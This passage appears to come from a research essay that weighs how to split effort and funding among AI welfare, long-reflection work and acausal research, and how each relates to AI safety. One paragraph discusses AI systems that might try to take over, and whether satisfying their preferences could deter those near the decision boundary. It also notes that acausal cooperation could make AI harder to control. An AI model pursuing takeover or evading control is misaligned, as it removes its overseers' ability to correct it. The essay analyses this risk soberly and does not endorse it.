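The first weight may also depend on *p*. When a good reflection is already very likely, more work can raise its chances only a little. Suppose that each doubling of effort removes a fixed fraction of the remaining chance of failure. The weight of long-reflection work is then 10(1 − *p*), so all three weights contain the factor 1 − *p*, which cancels. The shares are 45, 45 and 9 per cent whether *p* is 0.3 or 0.9. Under this assumption, the chance of a good reflection doesn't affect the split between the three areas, although it does affect how they compare with AI safety.

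A third possibility is that a reflection is hardest to influence when it is nearly certain or nearly hopeless. One weight with this shape is 40*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 10 when *p* is 0.5. The shares would be 75, 21 and 4 per cent with *p* at 0.9, and 50, 42 and 8 per cent with *p* at 0.3. This change in the shares is about 70 per cent as large as the change between the first two rows.

#### The cost of choosing the wrong value

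Someone who thinks 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely values of *p* should use their average, 0.6, because the first set of weights changes in proportion to *p*. The shares are then about 68, 27 and 5 per cent. This split is as bad as losing about 4 per cent of all effort if the true value is 0.3, and 12 per cent if it is 0.9. Planning for 0.9 when the true value is 0.3 is as bad as losing 32 per cent, and planning for 0.3 when it is 0.9 is as bad as losing 25 per cent. Using the average therefore protects fairly well against errors in *p*, but less well against a tenfold error in one of the weights.

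#### Where the next twenty researchers should go

The shares apply to everyone's combined effort, so a newcomer can't choose an area from them alone. Suppose 50 people work on AI welfare, ten on the long reflection and five on acausal research, as guessed above, and twenty more are ready to start. Whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.3, all twenty should go to long-reflection work. AI welfare already has most of the people in these three areas, and more than its ideal share, even though it is tiny compared with AI safety.

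If acausal stakes are ten times larger, about fifteen of the twenty should go to acausal research and five to long-reflection work. If long-reflection work is ten times less tractable, it should get none, with about twelve going to AI welfare and eight to acausal research. These answers depend on two headcounts that nobody has measured, so a simple survey of who works on what could be more useful than refining the weights further.

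### How success in one area changes the others

The calculation adds the benefits of the three areas as if they were independent. The factor 1 − *p* accounts for one connection between them, since a more likely reflection reduces the value of answering questions early. But some early answers become more valuable when a reflection is likely.

One example is which digital minds should take part in the reflection. Suppose that a reflection is worth 100 if its founders treat digital minds sensibly and 50 if they don't, and that research on AI welfare could make sensible treatment 10 percentage points more likely. The research is worth 5 if a reflection is certain, but only 1 if the chance is 20 per cent. For this part of AI welfare, the discount should therefore be *p* instead of 1 − *p*. The research also makes work on the reflection more valuable. If a future without a reflection is worth 5,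 raising the chance of a reflection by one percentage point is worth 0.70 when the founders have an even chance of treating digital minds sensibly, and 0.95 when they are certain to.

All three areas are also connected to AI safety. Birnbaum notes that AI systems sophisticated enough to have welfare are likely to be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so digital minds can have a good future only if catastrophe is prevented. Much of the value people attribute to AI safety also depends on those minds having lives worth living. AI safety and digital minds research can therefore make each other more valuable even while they compete for staff.

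Work in one area can also advance another. OscarD points out that some AI systems would try to take over however people treated them, and others never would. Treating a system well could change its decision only if it was near the boundary between these two groups. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20 per cent, and a tenth of that risk comes from systems near the boundary. Then satisfying their preferences could reduce the chance by at most 2 percentage points. That would be a large reduction for such a small field, but it would require only the narrow part of AI welfare research that studies what AI systems want and how people could provide it with few resources. One critic worries that, outside Redwood Research and Forethought, the field mostly neglects this part.

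A commenter on OscarD's essay went further and argued that AI risk and AI welfare are the same concern, because anything with enough agency to destroy civilisation must have interests worth considering. But a system might pursue a goal competently without feeling anything. People disagree about whether its goals would still matter morally, and a person can worry about takeover without answering that question.

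Success in one area can also set back another. Longview fears that public debate could err towards "overzealous sympathy" for AI models and block steps that would reduce risk. In that case the harm to AI safety would offset part of the benefit of AI welfare work, which should then get less weight than its supporters estimate. Acausal research has a similar problem if making AI systems cooperative with distant agents makes them harder to control.

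### Money, people and minimum sizes

The calculation treats effort as a single quantity, but money and people run out at different rates. Longview says the main obstacle to progress on digital minds is the small number of people in the field. Coefficient Giving says its own expansion is limited mainly by its grantmaking staff's time, and that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them.

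Even so, AI welfare was also short of money, at least for a while. After its first funding call closed, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* reported about $2.5 million of vetted projects that it could not yet pay for. That is less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026, so a donor could close the gap while taking little money from AI safety. At Longview's later fellowship rates of $55,000 to $150,000 a year, $2.5 million would cover 17 to 45 years of salary, before research costs.

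A much larger donation would soon exceed what the available people could use. Five per cent of AI safety's 2026 funding would be $90 million, enough for 600 fellows at the top rate in a field with fewer than 50 full-time workers. About 150 people attended the conference that Birnbaum describes, so the pool of possible recruits is larger than the field, but it is still fewer than 600.

If talent is scarcer than money, as OscarD thinks, AI welfare may deserve a larger share of the money than of the people. The opposite may be true of acausal research, which needs a few people with unusual skills and very little money. Long-reflection work may need lawyers, diplomats and historians, few of whom would otherwise have worked on AI safety, so it could take fewer people from the other areas than its headcount suggests.

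Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spend more on computing and to raise salaries to compete for talented staff. Higher salaries may help AI safety organisations recruit from AI companies, but they may also make a fellowship in digital minds less attractive to somebody who could do either. This difference could grow if much more money arrives. Stan (2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*) estimates a possible next wave of $40 billion a year, which depends on two stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. This applies especially to the smallest fields, which have the fewest people who can train others.

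Teams also have a minimum size. With *p* at 0.9, a movement with 30 researchers should assign half a person to acausal research. If a useful team needs three people, the movement has to give the area either 10 per cent of its researchers or none. Giving it 10 per cent instead of 2 loses as much value as cutting the movement's total effort by about 5 per cent, or one and a half people. The movement may do better to leave the area to another group, if one exists. But the minimum may not be high, since the field growth analysis lists more than twenty AI safety groups with three people or fewer.

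Finally, researchers differ in skill, and some people in AI safety believe that a handful of them will produce most of the results. If nine out of ten researchers achieve 1 unit each and the tenth achieves 91, the average is 10 but the typical researcher achieves 1. A funder hiring many people can plan around the average, but a person who knows they are not the exceptional one should expect to achieve much less and give more weight to areas that need ordinary competence.

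People are also better suited to some areas than others. Suppose an engineer would do 10 units of good in AI safety and 2 in AI welfare, while a philosopher would do 3 in AI safety and 4 in AI welfare. Together they do 14 units if each works in their better area, and 5 if they swap. No plausible change in how effort is divided among the areas would make that much difference to the good two people do, which is why Birnbaum thinks personal fit could be the greatest influence on how much good somebody does.

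### Whose resources, which period and which moral view

All three cases depend on a forecast of what later people and AI systems will do without help. Each also relies on rough guesses by a few authors, many of whom read and cite one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The proposals differ in whose resources they divide. For AI welfare, the debate week's 5 per cent of the movement's spending would be about $49 million a year. Fish's 5 per cent of AI safety funding would be about $90 million at the 2026 level, and Greenblatt's 0.2 per cent would be $20 million at a company that spends $10 billion. A company could meet Greenblatt's target while charities gave nothing, and its spending would not appear in any of the funding totals above. Proposals for acausal research and the long reflection usually concern a few researchers and donors, since companies have shown less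 interest in paying for this work.

The cases also cover different periods. Greenblatt's plan is for a company whose AI systems are already powerful, while the case for preparing a long reflection covers the years before superintelligence arrives. The debate week never specified a period. Aldred's and Christiano's comparisons have no dates either, so it is unclear when a share of effort based on those comparisons should apply.

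The moral views differ most. The discount of 1 − *p* doesn't apply to near-term suffering, so the shares depend on how much a person cares about it. If near-term suffering supplies 1 of AI welfare's 10 units of weight and *p* is 0.9, AI welfare has a weight of 1.9, compared with 1 if all 10 units were discounted. Its share rises from 9 to 16 per cent. Someone who cares only about the near term would give the other two areas almost nothing.

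Acausal research depends on a view about rational choice as well as a moral one. Someone certain of causal decision theory would give acausal research a weight of zero and, with *p* at 0.3, divide the effort 59 to 41 between long-reflection work and AI welfare. Someone who doubts that moral questions have answers would instead lower the weight on long-reflection work. Funders will probably have to decide before either disagreement is resolved, and more precise estimates of tractability would not resolve them.
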